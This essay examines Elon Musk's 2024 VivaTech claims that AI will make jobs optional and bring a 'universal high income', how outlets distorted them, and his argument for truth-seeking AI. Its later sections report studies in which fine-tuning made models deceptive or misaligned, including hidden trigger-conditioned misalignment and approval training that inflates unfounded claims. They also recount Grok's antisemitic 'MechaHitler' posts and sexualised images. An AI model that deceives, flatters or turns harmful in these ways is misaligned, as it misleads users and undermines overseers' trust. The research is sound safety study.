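# Elon Musk at VivaTech 2024 on AI, optional jobs and "universal high income"

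## The Paris session and what Musk had said before it

On 23 May 2024 Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, answered questions by video link at Viva Technology, a technology fair in Paris. Somebody in the audience asked whether AI might take his job. Musk replied that in a "benign scenario" probably nobody would have a job and everyone would have a "universal high income", his phrase for a future in which people can have nearly all the goods and services they want. He put the chance of the benign scenario at about 80%. News outlets repeated the remark widely, partly because Musk had warned for about ten years that AI might destroy humanity and by 2024 was running a company that built it. He had made most of his points about work before, some as early as 2016.

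### The fair and the session

Viva Technology, or VivaTech, is an annual fair for start-ups, investors and large companies. Publicis, an advertising group, and Les Echos, a newspaper publisher, founded it in 2016. Ahmed (2026), in *I had to turn down President Obama*, calls it Europe's biggest tech conference. The eighth edition ran from 22 to 25 May 2024, with AI as its main theme, and drew more than 165,000 visitors. In the welcome speeches, recorded in Dailymotion's *Opening & Welcome*, the organisers cited around 3,000 start-ups and 2,500 investors, and listed Tesla's Cybertruck pickup among the things to see.

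Musk was a late addition, announced by VivaTech (2024) on 21 May, two days before he spoke. The session's title, "Everything you always wanted to know about Elon Musk (but were afraid to ask)", was adapted from a Woody Allen film. Maurice Lévy, co-president of the fair and chairman of Publicis's supervisory board, would open the session before handing over to the audience. It was held in the Dôme de Paris, a 4,000-seat hall that usually puts on musicals, according to EM360Tech. Musk had filled the hall the year before, when he came in person and spoke to about 4,000 people, as Berthelot (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says ‘corrosive’ Twitter is improving for most users*. In 2024 he did not come in person because, he said, he was attending his son's graduation.

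Musk took questions on many subjects. Davies (2024), in *Life on Mars, ‘honest’ AI, and a job-free future*, reports his answers on when the first people would reach Mars (within ten years, perhaps seven or eight), aliens, children and social media, and what he would tell his younger self if he could travel in time. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Take Your Job (Bad)* counted only two questions from reporters in the whole session, one from CNBC and one from Business Insider, both about Tesla. Bloomberg's *Musk Refuses to Say If He’s Still Committed to Cheaper Tesla EVs* (2024) describes both exchanges. The first reporter asked whether new American tariffs on Chinese electric cars cleared the way for a cheaper Tesla. Musk said that such questions were hard for the head of a listed company to answer. The video feed then dropped out for several minutes, and when he came back he said he doubted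 that the subject would interest the audience. He spoke briefly about tariffs but did not address a cheaper car. The second reporter had begun to ask about Tesla's falling sales and share price when Musk stopped her, saying that Business Insider was not "a real publication".

The best-known thing Musk said that day was an improvised reply to a question about himself. Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* reports that he was asked whether he worried about losing his own job to AI, and what he would do if it happened. Neither reporter who reached the microphone asked who would pay for a universal high income, or when. The host was also unlikely to press him, since Tesla was exhibiting in Hall 2 and Lévy was on record calling him "the incomparable Elon Musk". These are reasons to read the answer as a loose sketch of a view he already held, and to look for the view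 itself in his earlier, fuller statements.

### What Musk stood to gain

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) reports that he chaired OpenAI jointly with Sam Altman at its founding, contributed to its original $1 billion of funding, left in 2018 citing a conflict of interest with Tesla, and afterwards became one of its critics.

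In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. That June he told the VivaTech audience, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," but said he had wanted his opinion on the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). In July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

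Tesla gave Musk a second commercial stake in the future he described. In 2021 the company disclosed that it was working on a humanoid robot, and Musk acknowledged then that the robot would probably replace human workers. Musk was asking investors to bet that his two businesses would sell the AI and robots if these end up providing every good and service.

Within days of the Paris session, xAI raised $6 billion from investors who valued the ten-month-old company at $24 billion, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers*. Tesla's shares, meanwhile, had lost almost 30% since January. Bloomberg attributed the fall to disappointing sales and a fear that Musk cared more about self-driving vehicles than about selling cars. Tesla therefore had a greater need than xAI for investors to believe that machines would soon do all the work, since shareholders who believed this could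 forgive a quarter of poor car sales.

Musk's interest in the prediction doesn't make it false, nor does it explain where the prediction came from. He was forecasting mass automation more than six years before xAI existed, though Tesla was already pursuing self-driving cars and automated factories. His interest may have more to do with how cheerful the forecast became, so the order of his statements is worth following.

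### From basic income to high income

Musk began with an idea others had developed, universal basic income, which is a regular payment from the state to every person, whatever they earn, usually meant to cover basic needs. *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) describes a sum that would pay for housing and food and little else. The argument from automation is that as machines take over transport, farming and manufacturing, employers need less labour while output keeps growing, so without some redistribution the gains go to a few people and inequality rises fast. By 2016 the idea had admirers in Silicon Valley, where the start-up investor Y Combinator was preparing a small trial, but Swiss voters had just rejected it by a wide margin.

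In a CNBC interview on 4 November 2016, Musk said there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a basic income "or something like that", because he was not sure what else one would do. He expected people to benefit by having more leisure and time for more complex and interesting things.

Three months later he was both surer and gloomier. In February 2017, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, he told the Emirati minister Mohammad Al Gergawi that a basic income was "going to be necessary". The Basic Income Earth Network, an international group that follows the policy, printed the passage in full, and it contains nearly everything he would say in Paris. Robots would do more and more jobs better than people. Output would be very high and almost everything would become cheap. After that would come the "much harder challenge" of how people were to find meaning, since many get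 it from their employment and might feel useless without it. He was careful not to sound pleased. "These are not things I wish will happen," he said; he merely thought them probable. (The same article traces the word "necessary" back to the CNBC interview, but in the words that Morris quotes from it Musk went no further than a good chance.)

Newsweek reported that Musk also said in Dubai that driving, in its various forms, was the largest single source of employment, and that driverless vehicles would disrupt it over the next 20 years and could put 12 to 15% of the workforce out of a job. He added that within ten years it would be unusual for a factory to make a car that was not driverless. These figures are open to doubt, but they can be checked because they specify an industry, a share of workers and a date, whereas his later predictions covered all jobs and gave no date.

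Musk continued to speak of basic income for some years. In 2018 he posted that a universal income would be necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs, and he said something similar when Tesla presented its robot plans in 2021. That changed on 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had just closed the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, and that evening he interviewed Musk at Lancaster House in London before more than 300 business leaders.

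Sunak asked what AI would do to people's jobs. Newspapers worded Musk's reply slightly differently, but a recording on Dailymotion confirms that he said "there will come a point where no job is needed". He said people could have a job if they wanted one for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything, though it was hard to say exactly when. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying later in the conversation, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." He called this a kind of equalizer, because everyone would have access to the technology.

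He did not explain the difference, as McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) noted in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*. They wondered whether he was joining other technology investors who had turned against basic income. Marc Andreessen had written a few weeks earlier that it would turn people into "zoo animals". A less flattering guess is that Musk, who had launched xAI that summer, preferred to promise riches rather than a dole because he was selling AI. Nothing he said in London confirms either explanation.

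Whatever the motive, Musk changed more than the amount. A basic income is a policy that a state pays for through taxes, at a set rate, and that voters can reject, as the Swiss did. In Dubai, Musk was talking about a policy that governments would be forced to adopt. The high income he described in London looks more like a standard of living that comes with the technology, because the machines produce plenty and everyone can use them. If that is what he meant, he had dropped the question of who pays. But access to a clever machine is not an income, and people who lose their wages still need a claim on what the machines produce. The argument for a basic income had started from that need.

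Sunak did not take up the point about money, but he objected that "work gives you meaning" and asked where people would get their drive and purpose if a large part of it were taken away. He also argued that AI would not take work away. In the fullest version of his reply, quoted in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* (Villegas, 2023), he said people should see AI "much more as a co-pilot" than as a replacement. He described it as a tool that could help almost everybody do their job better and faster, and said "that's how we're already seeing it being deployed". For those who had to adapt, his answer was a world-class education system.

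Sunak had political reasons to defend work. Forrest (2023) pointed out in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* that his own party was pressing him to get more Britons back into it. But his co-pilot reply didn't rebut Musk, because it described how firms used AI in 2023, while Musk was predicting where the technology would end up. Both could be right if AI assists workers at first and replaces them later. To disagree with Musk, Sunak would have had to explain why AI would stop short of doing the whole job, and he didn't try. The two men were closer on the question of meaning than the headlines about a clash suggested, since Musk also conceded that people might struggle to find meaning without a career. Musk still thought the change was "probably a good thing", because so many jobs are dangerous or tedious.

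### What was new in Paris

Musk's Paris answer added little to what he had said in Dubai and London. By November 2023 he had already predicted the end of jobs, optional work and plentiful goods, used the phrase "universal high income" and raised the worry about meaning. He gave no more detail in Paris, and Kelly (2024), in *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*, observed that he again did not say what a universal high income would look like. But his judgment of the loss of work had changed since 2017, when he expected it but did not wish for it. By 2024 it was part of the scenario he called benign.

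Musk's 80% estimate may be what was new in Paris. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024) quotes him as calling the benign scenario "probably 80% likely if you ask my opinion", and Fox Business reported the same figure. In London he had been less precise, saying that AI would "most likely" be a force for good and that the probability of its going bad was "not 0%".

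Musk had given a similar estimate in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit in California, where he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20% and said he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. That implies an 80 to 90% chance that humanity survives, close to the 80% he gave in Paris. The new step in Paris was to attach the figure to a particular future, in which nobody needs to work and everyone has what they need. This is a stronger claim, because humanity could survive AI without everyone becoming rich. Most people might keep their jobs, or AI might take the jobs and enrich only the owners of the machines. Musk's two scenarios, the benign one and the one in which "we're in deep trouble", don't obviously cover either outcome.

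## What Musk said about jobs and meaning, and how it was reported

### The jobs answer

Reporters agree on the core of Musk's answer but differ slightly on the question. Fox Business and Gizmodo reported that someone asked about Musk's own job, while Davies, writing the same day, reported the question as whether AI would take "our" jobs. Musk's answer was about everyone's jobs and began, "In a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job."

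Musk went on to describe a universal high income and plentiful goods under the same condition. In the fullest record, by Pringle, he repeated the words "in that benign scenario" before mentioning either. He said only that "all bets are off" and "we're in deep trouble" in the negative scenario, according to Fox Business.

Musk gave the benign scenario as a whole an 80% chance. He did not say that 80% of jobs would go, or that there was an 80% chance of everyone being out of work by some year. He said that people would "probably" have no jobs if AI turned out well. If "probably" means more than 50%, the chance of a future that is both benign and jobless is between 40% and 80%. The overall chance that everyone loses their job could be higher, since a bad outcome might also put people out of work. Musk may not have meant anything so exact. His estimate suggests he was fairly optimistic that day,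 but it can't be checked as a forecast because he gave no basis for it, no date by which to judge it and no test of "benign" beyond plenty for everyone.

He also made the point about work in different words, saying that "long term" any job would be optional and people could work "as kinda like a hobby" while AI and robots supplied whatever they wanted. "Long term" is the only hint of timing that reporters recorded, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says all jobs will be optional in the future* (2024) omits it from the same sentence.

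There is evidence that many people would choose to work even if work were optional. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their jobs. Most said they would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it, and that share was about the same among low and high earners. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed research on people who do not work or do not need to, and report that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins.

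Musk's two statements are consistent if by "job" he meant work that somebody else needs done. A lottery winner who goes back to the office still has an employer who wants her there. In the future Musk described, robots would do her work better, so her job would be more like a hobby, such as gardening or amateur dramatics.

### Meaning, the brain and the Culture novels

Musk said that once goods and services were taken care of, the remaining question would be about meaning. If computers and robots "can do everything better than you," he asked, "does your life have meaning?" He suggested in Paris that people might still have a role because they "give AI meaning". He had raised the same worry earlier in Dubai and London, and Storyboard18's *Billionaire Elon Musk warns about “a crisis of meaning”* (2024) reports that he returned to it in Cannes a month later.

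Musk explained this by comparing AI to a part of the brain. He said the limbic system holds our instincts and feelings, while the cortex thinks, plans and constantly tries to make the limbic system happy. He suggested that AI might be another layer, smarter than the cortex and working to please it, and that perhaps people give AI its purpose. In Gizmodo's version, he then trails off with "yea so…".

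Musk's comparison assumes that an AI would try to please its users, which he would need to show. A cortex serves the limbic system because the two belong to one animal and live or die together. An AI that a company builds and trains has no such tie to its users, and whether it will try to please them is a large part of what separates the benign scenario from the negative one. Musk had also asked what would give human lives meaning, but the comparison only suggests what might give the AI a purpose. Granting a person's every wish wouldn't necessarily give that person anything to do.

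Elsewhere in the session, Musk described a more active role for people. Tom's Guide reports that he spoke of another layer above the limbic system and the cortex, through which people communicate with their phones and computers at a sustained output of only 10 bits per second. He hopes brain implants made by his company Neuralink will raise that rate, and he claimed this could give people an advantage as superintelligence (AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task) develops. This hope of keeping up with machines seems at odds with a scenario in which they do everything better than people.

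Musk pointed to the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as a model for this future, and Kelly quotes him as calling them "the best envisioning of a future AI". The books describe a post-scarcity society, where goods are so plentiful that nobody has to work or pay for them, and humanoids live in relative harmony with intelligent machines. When Musk returned to the novels in 2025, he said that money doesn't exist in them, and Fortune (2025) noted that Banks called himself a socialist. Because the Culture has no incomes, it is an awkward model for a universal high income, though it fits better with Musk's statement that machines will provide whatever people want. The novels also aren't evidence that such a future is likely, since Banks invented how the machines behave.

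### Does being outdone make a life meaningless?

Musk phrased his worry as a question, but it implies an argument: machines will do everything better than you, so your life may have no meaning. That argument needs an unstated premise, something like "a life has meaning only if it contains something useful that nobody and nothing else could do better."

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes up the problem in his book *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what is left for them once human effort serves no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Bostrom's website prints a one-word endorsement ("Yeah") from Musk, who evidently knew of the book.

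Bostrom separates two problems that Musk treated as one. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" for the loss of jobs and "deep redundancy" for a state in which human effort is pointless even in things people do for their own sake. For example, tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and brain editing could give you a new skill without study. Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a relatively superficial problem. His remedy is a leisure culture, which would teach people to live well through art, sport, games, nature, food and conversation, and he describes historical precedents.

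Research on people without jobs gives Musk some support. Chan and colleagues find that retirees are generally content with their lives if they chose to stop working, whereas losing a job involuntarily harms life satisfaction and health, and not only through lost income. Unemployed people can even feel better when they reach retirement age, though their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects pensioners to work. Much of the unhappiness of being jobless therefore seems to come from other people's expectations and from having had no choice. If everyone stopped working at once, those expectations might fade, but nobody in Musk's scenario would have chosen to be outperformed by robots. Jacobs and Chan's team both have ties to Google DeepMind, an AI developer, but their conclusions do little to serve its interests, since both doubt that a guaranteed income alone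 could replace what people get from work.

However, none of the people in these studies live among machines that outdo them at everything. A retiree who volunteers at a hospital, for example, is useful there. For Musk's stronger condition we have only argument, and the missing premise, as I have put it, is too strong. Most people already do nearly everything worse than somebody else and do not conclude that their lives are pointless.

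Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells Bostrom's example of Mount Everest. Anyone who just wants to be at the top can already hire a helicopter, but climbers regard that as cheating. When the point is to do something yourself, a machine cannot do it for you, let alone do it better. Other activities require a particular person, so a robot could not have taken Musk's place at his son's graduation.

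A weaker premise, that a meaningful life must add some good to the world that would otherwise be missing, is harder to dismiss. An average doctor meets this standard today because the best doctors cannot see every patient, but she would no longer meet it if tireless machines could. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds a similar view, and Bostrom concedes that life in Bostrom's utopia would lack a crucial ingredient on Metz's theory. He replies that people can also orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would give them better opportunities to do so. He adds that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but incomplete because Bostrom neither defends his theory of meaning against its rivals nor explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, and without this nobody can tell whether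 the added pleasure would justify the loss of meaning.

Bostrom also suggests ways people could still make a difference, but these are less convincing. One person might pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb benefits someone. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer finds this gimmicky, which seems right. Ritual is a more convincing example, because no robot can fast on your behalf, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. The reviewer doubts that even sport would survive, because a computer that knew your genes and training could predict exactly how much you would lift. That seems a better objection to watching weightlifting than to doing it, since plenty of amateur runners race even though they know roughly where they will finish.

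So if machines do things better than people, it does not generally follow that people's lives lack meaning. But the argument has some force for people who need to be needed, and there may be many of them. A third of the workers in Jacobs's survey valued their job chiefly for its purpose, for learning or for feeling that they contribute to society. Most of that group said they would turn to volunteering or caring for others if they had a guaranteed income, but Musk's robots would presumably do those things better too.

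### What the press changed

Kelly's story for CNN, which local stations also ran, had the headline "Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs". Its first quotation from Musk was "Probably none of us will have a job", without the words "in a benign scenario" that came just before. Kelly also left out the 80% and the negative scenario, so the story presented one of Musk's two possible futures as a flat prediction. Other outlets fit the condition into their headlines. Tom's Guide used "if we're lucky", and HCAMag's *Elon Musk* (2024) used "benign". Fox Business left the condition out of its headline but included it in the line below, and both Fox Business and Pringle reported the 80%.

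Kelly's article also changed Musk's claim about income. Musk said there "will be" a universal high income, but Kelly wrote that there would need to be one "for this scenario to work". This turned his prediction into a requirement that somebody would have to meet. Kelly mentioned the government only to explain, correctly, what a universal basic income is.

Other outlets added a government role to Musk's proposal. Windows Central's *Elon Musk predicts AI will claim everyone's job*, which cited CNN, reported him as saying that the government would need to provide the income, and The Independent's *No one is safe* (2024) reported him as saying that it would need to implement it. Pringle, Fox Business and Gizmodo, who quote the answer at greater length, record no mention of a government. The mistake persisted in later coverage. A year later, Windows Central described the scheme as "sponsored by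 government", and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) called the idea a universal basic income, the term Musk had rejected. Ten days after that, another Fortune story (2026) described the high income as "usually from the government". Musk did call for federal checks, but not until April 2026, nearly two years after the Paris event, in a post quoted in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

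The Independent made two further changes. Kelly had reported that experts largely expected jobs requiring emotional intelligence and human contact to survive, including those of teachers and mental health professionals. The Independent attributed this view to Musk, writing that he "hinted" such jobs might be safe, although his answer had allowed for no exceptions. It also quoted him as calling the income "somewhat of a leveller, an equaliser", but he had said this to Rishi Sunak in November 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The newspaper's own video clip, *AI is ‘magic genie’ that could bring ‘universal high income’*, also places the remark in that conversation.

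Musk said "long term", but Windows Central reported "the near future". Sarcina's *Elon Musk* (2024), in the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, used the same phrase, though it noted that Musk had not explained how the income would be created or distributed. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk suggests AI could make all human jobs obsolete* reported the 80% as the chance that AI would replace all human work. Blaze took quotations from Fox, and Fox Business had paraphrased the estimate as an 80% chance that people would not need jobs and would have all they needed. Blaze's version omitted the second half, which made a hopeful estimate sound alarming.

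The big news agencies led on cars. Bloomberg began with Musk's refusal to discuss a cheaper Tesla. Reuters, whose story ran in DispatchLIVE's *Tesla’s Musk says he opposes US tariffs on Chinese EVs*, led on the new American tariffs and left out AI and jobs. In January Musk had told analysts that without trade barriers Chinese carmakers would "demolish" most of their rivals, but now he said he was in favour of no tariffs. His reversal on a live trade dispute was more newsworthy than an old forecast about jobs that gave no date. Karen Tso of CNBC had asked the tariff question, and according to CNBC's report, carried by NBC San Diego (2024), some of the audience left while Musk's video link was down.

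The wording of Musk's dismissal of the Business Insider reporter also changed in the retelling. Bloomberg and Gizmodo both report that he denied Business Insider was "a real publication", whereas 21CTO's *Elon Musk’s VivaTech Talk*, a republished summary, says he called it "not a serious publication".

Gizmodo objected that AI already threatened people on low and middle incomes, who had no universal high income and not much of a safety net. The other outlets mostly passed over this point. Gizmodo cited reported layoffs of translators at the language-learning company Duolingo as it moved to AI, and a project involving the chipmaker Nvidia to develop AI nurses at $9 an hour. Kelly offered some reassurance by citing MIT researchers, who had found in January 2024 that employers were adopting AI more slowly than many feared and that most of the jobs thought vulnerable were not yet worth automating.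 That finding bears on how many people were losing work in 2024, but it is little help to those who did. Gizmodo's objection does not refute Musk's long-term forecast, but he had said nothing about the years in between. Chan and colleagues find that the harm from losing a job begins at once and can be permanent, so a high income in the long term may come too late for the people who lose their jobs first.

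## What he said about AI risk and xAI, and how those claims have fared

Musk ended the Paris session by naming AI as his biggest fear, as Quartz and Kelly both reported. This is consistent with his estimate, moments earlier, that a benign outcome was 80% likely, since a 20% chance of "deep trouble" is reason enough for fear.

Musk also complained that the systems built by OpenAI, Google and Meta were "not maximally truth-seeking", by which he meant, according to Quartz, that they were politically correct. Davies reports his argument that political correctness is often untrue, so anyone who trains a model to respect it is "programming AI to lie". He said xAI would train its chatbot Grok to say what is true even when the truth is unpopular. He admitted that Grok had "a lot of catching up" to do, but thought it could compete with OpenAI and Google by the end of 2024.

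Coconote's *Conversation with Elon Musk* (2024), a set of machine-written notes on the session, attributes to Musk two further remarks that reporters passed over. One is that large AI models need regulatory oversight, and the other is that Neuralink's implants could help align AI, or make it pursue what people want. The notes are a poor guide to his wording, as they give half the communication speed that Tom's Guide reported. The hope for Neuralink is doubtful in any case, because an implant would let people tell an AI more quickly what they want, but slow communication is not the main reason that AI systems misbehave.

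### The argument from lying

Musk argues that training a model to say false things makes it deceptive, and that a deceptive superintelligence would be dangerous. A truth-seeking system, he says, would be curious and would keep humanity around to watch it develop. He made this last argument when he launched xAI in 2023, saying that "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred truth-seeking to programming morality into a machine, because then "you have to ask whose morality".

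His example of the danger was Google's chatbot Gemini, which told users early in 2024 that it would be wrong to misgender a well-known transgender woman even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A powerful system that acted on that judgement would be dangerous. But Gemini's answer was a terrible moral judgement rather than a lie, because it made no false factual claim. It is therefore better evidence against giving a machine one rigid rule than against training it to deceive.

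Musk later gave a better example in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson: HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, so it kills them in order to deliver their bodies without revealing the secret. According to 钛媒体's edited Chinese text of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie or to accept contradictions. HAL is fictional, but researchers have run experiments on something similar.

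### Does training a model to say false things make it dangerous?

The best-known result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer never mentioned. When asked about other things, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Such misaligned answers rose from none to about 20%, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026).

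In one of that study's controls, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting model passed the same tests. The code was just as insecure, but the model was not deceiving anyone by writing it. The deception therefore seemed to cause the harmful behavior, as Musk would expect.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, while good advice on those subjects had no such effect. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Training on bad advice strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model that the researchers call a "toxic persona". They could make the original model misbehave by turning this pattern up, and reduce misbehavior in the models trained on bad advice by turning it down.

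Most of the claims Musk objects to, though, are not harmful in the way that insecure code and bad medical advice are. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) came closer to his case by training models on falsehoods with no harmful content. They produced wrong answers to questions in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each level. After training on mildly wrong arithmetic, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most wrong arithmetic. The model had learned to give false answers, but it had lost little general ability and still gave true answers a higher probability when it had to choose between options.

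The same team then changed single facts about recent events, using two kinds of training data. The first came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The second described a whole world in which the fact was true. The first kind produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on it, misalignment rose almost linearly with how strongly the model still represented the truth (a correlation of 0.96).

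This is the best evidence Musk has, and it is stronger than anything he offered in Paris. But it does not show that truth itself makes a model safer. A model that came to believe a falsehood was safer than one that only recited it, so a company could reduce this risk by making its propaganda more convincing to the model. The finding also applies to xAI if its engineers push Grok towards opinions that its other training contradicts, whichever political side those opinions favour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training a model to deflect questions or withhold information, which is much of what people mean when they call a chatbot politically correct.

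How much of this would survive in a commercial product is disputed. Developers mix a little bad data into a lot of good data, and Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 good examples. But *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that 1% of bad samples was enough to cause dishonest behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a fix may only hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a question looked like a coding task, even after training on 10,000 good examples. The educational control also misbehaved when the researchers put cues from its training into the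 questions.

Another, more ordinary way to make a model deceptive is to reward it for pleasing people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made positive claims without good grounds, before and after training on human approval, a standard method in the industry. When the model lacked information about the truth, such claims rose from 20.9% of cases to 84.5%. When it had information that the truth was negative, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. This training had nothing to do with politics, so Musk may be right that the industry trains its models to deceive but wrong about the main cause.

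Few people would dispute the second step. If a system much smarter than its makers lied to them, they could not trust anything it told them about its plans, and they might not find out in time.

### Would a curious AI look after people?

The argument breaks down at the third step. The blogger Scott Alexander answered it within days of xAI's launch in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), writing that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this rarely ends well for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know about us and then lose interest, or decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest would take fewer resources than keeping a civilisation going.

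Perfect accuracy would not make an AI safe. An AI could know every fact about human pain without wanting to prevent it, because knowing what people want doesn't entail wanting them to get it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, go further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a machine that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

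Alexander's second objection was that nobody could build a maximally curious AI. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious and hope the system has acquired the motive they intended, but many other motives would produce the same behaviour in training. He thought a company should first make an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people.

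Musk now partly concedes the objection. He told Isaacson that a superintelligence probably won't care about us much, and compared our position to that of chimpanzees, which people mostly leave alone in their habitat. The comparison works against him, because chimpanzees are endangered even though humans are curious about them and know a great deal about them.

A defender of Musk can make a good case for a smaller claim. Honesty may not be enough to make an AI safe, but it makes every other safety measure easier, because people testing an honest system can ask what it intends and believe the answer. The experiments also show that teaching a model to say what it disbelieves can damage behaviour that seems unrelated to honesty. They weaken one of Alexander's replies to Musk as well. Musk had worried that a model trained to be good might flip into its opposite, and Alexander answered that ChatGPT,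 despite its training against Nazism, never started hailing Hitler. Two years later, Betley's team got an OpenAI model to praise Nazis by training it on bad behaviour. This did not show that training in good behaviour flips by itself, but the opposite character was evidently easier to produce than Alexander supposed. The smaller claim supports making AI honest as one safeguard among several, but it gives no reason to expect that an honest AI would want to keep humans around.

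### Grok's record

xAI missed Musk's deadline, though not by much. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and went straight to the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes between models. When Grok 4 followed in July, Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world", as Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported. Grok did not stay in front. By October 2026 Musk was discussing with Isaacson how he had rebuilt xAI from scratch. He said it had begun as a side project, that politics had then distracted him for a year, and that he had properly returned to the company only a little over a year before.

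xAI did worse on truthfulness than on speed. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. On 8 July, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X, Musk's social network, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it.

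Four days later xAI apologized and blamed a change in the code around the model. The change was live for 16 hours and had left Grok open to influence from users' posts, including extremist ones. It had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Yudkowsky and Soares point to another instruction, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On either account, xAI tried to remove political correctness from Grok, and the bot ended up echoing bigots, evidently without following the condition about substantiation. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which is the fault that *Machine Bullshit* measured and has little to do with the one he had found in Gemini.

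Grok was meant to follow the evidence, but it also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI had to tell it not to look up what he or the company had said on controversial subjects. Musk blamed the underlying model and proposed training new versions on cleaned data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. They traced the features behind misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on questions and answers written from the same material did, so example answers may affect a model's behaviour more than the documents it is trained on.

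Grok's worst failure of 2026 came in January, when X users had it turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. An honest AI can still produce such images, so the failure is a less extreme example of the fruit-fly objection.

At VivaTech, Musk also presented Grok as open source. Two months earlier, xAI had released the weights of Grok-1, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and run it. xAI released Grok 2.5 the same way in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 had made it out of date.

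### Who answers for xAI now

X and xAI merged in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, so SpaceX is now responsible for Grok. xAI's safety framework, published in August 2025, allowed a model to be released if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. That is a low bar for a company founded on truth-seeking. The newsletter writer thezvi called the framework "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

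SpaceX has since made firmer commitments, at least on paper. It is one of six companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises made with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

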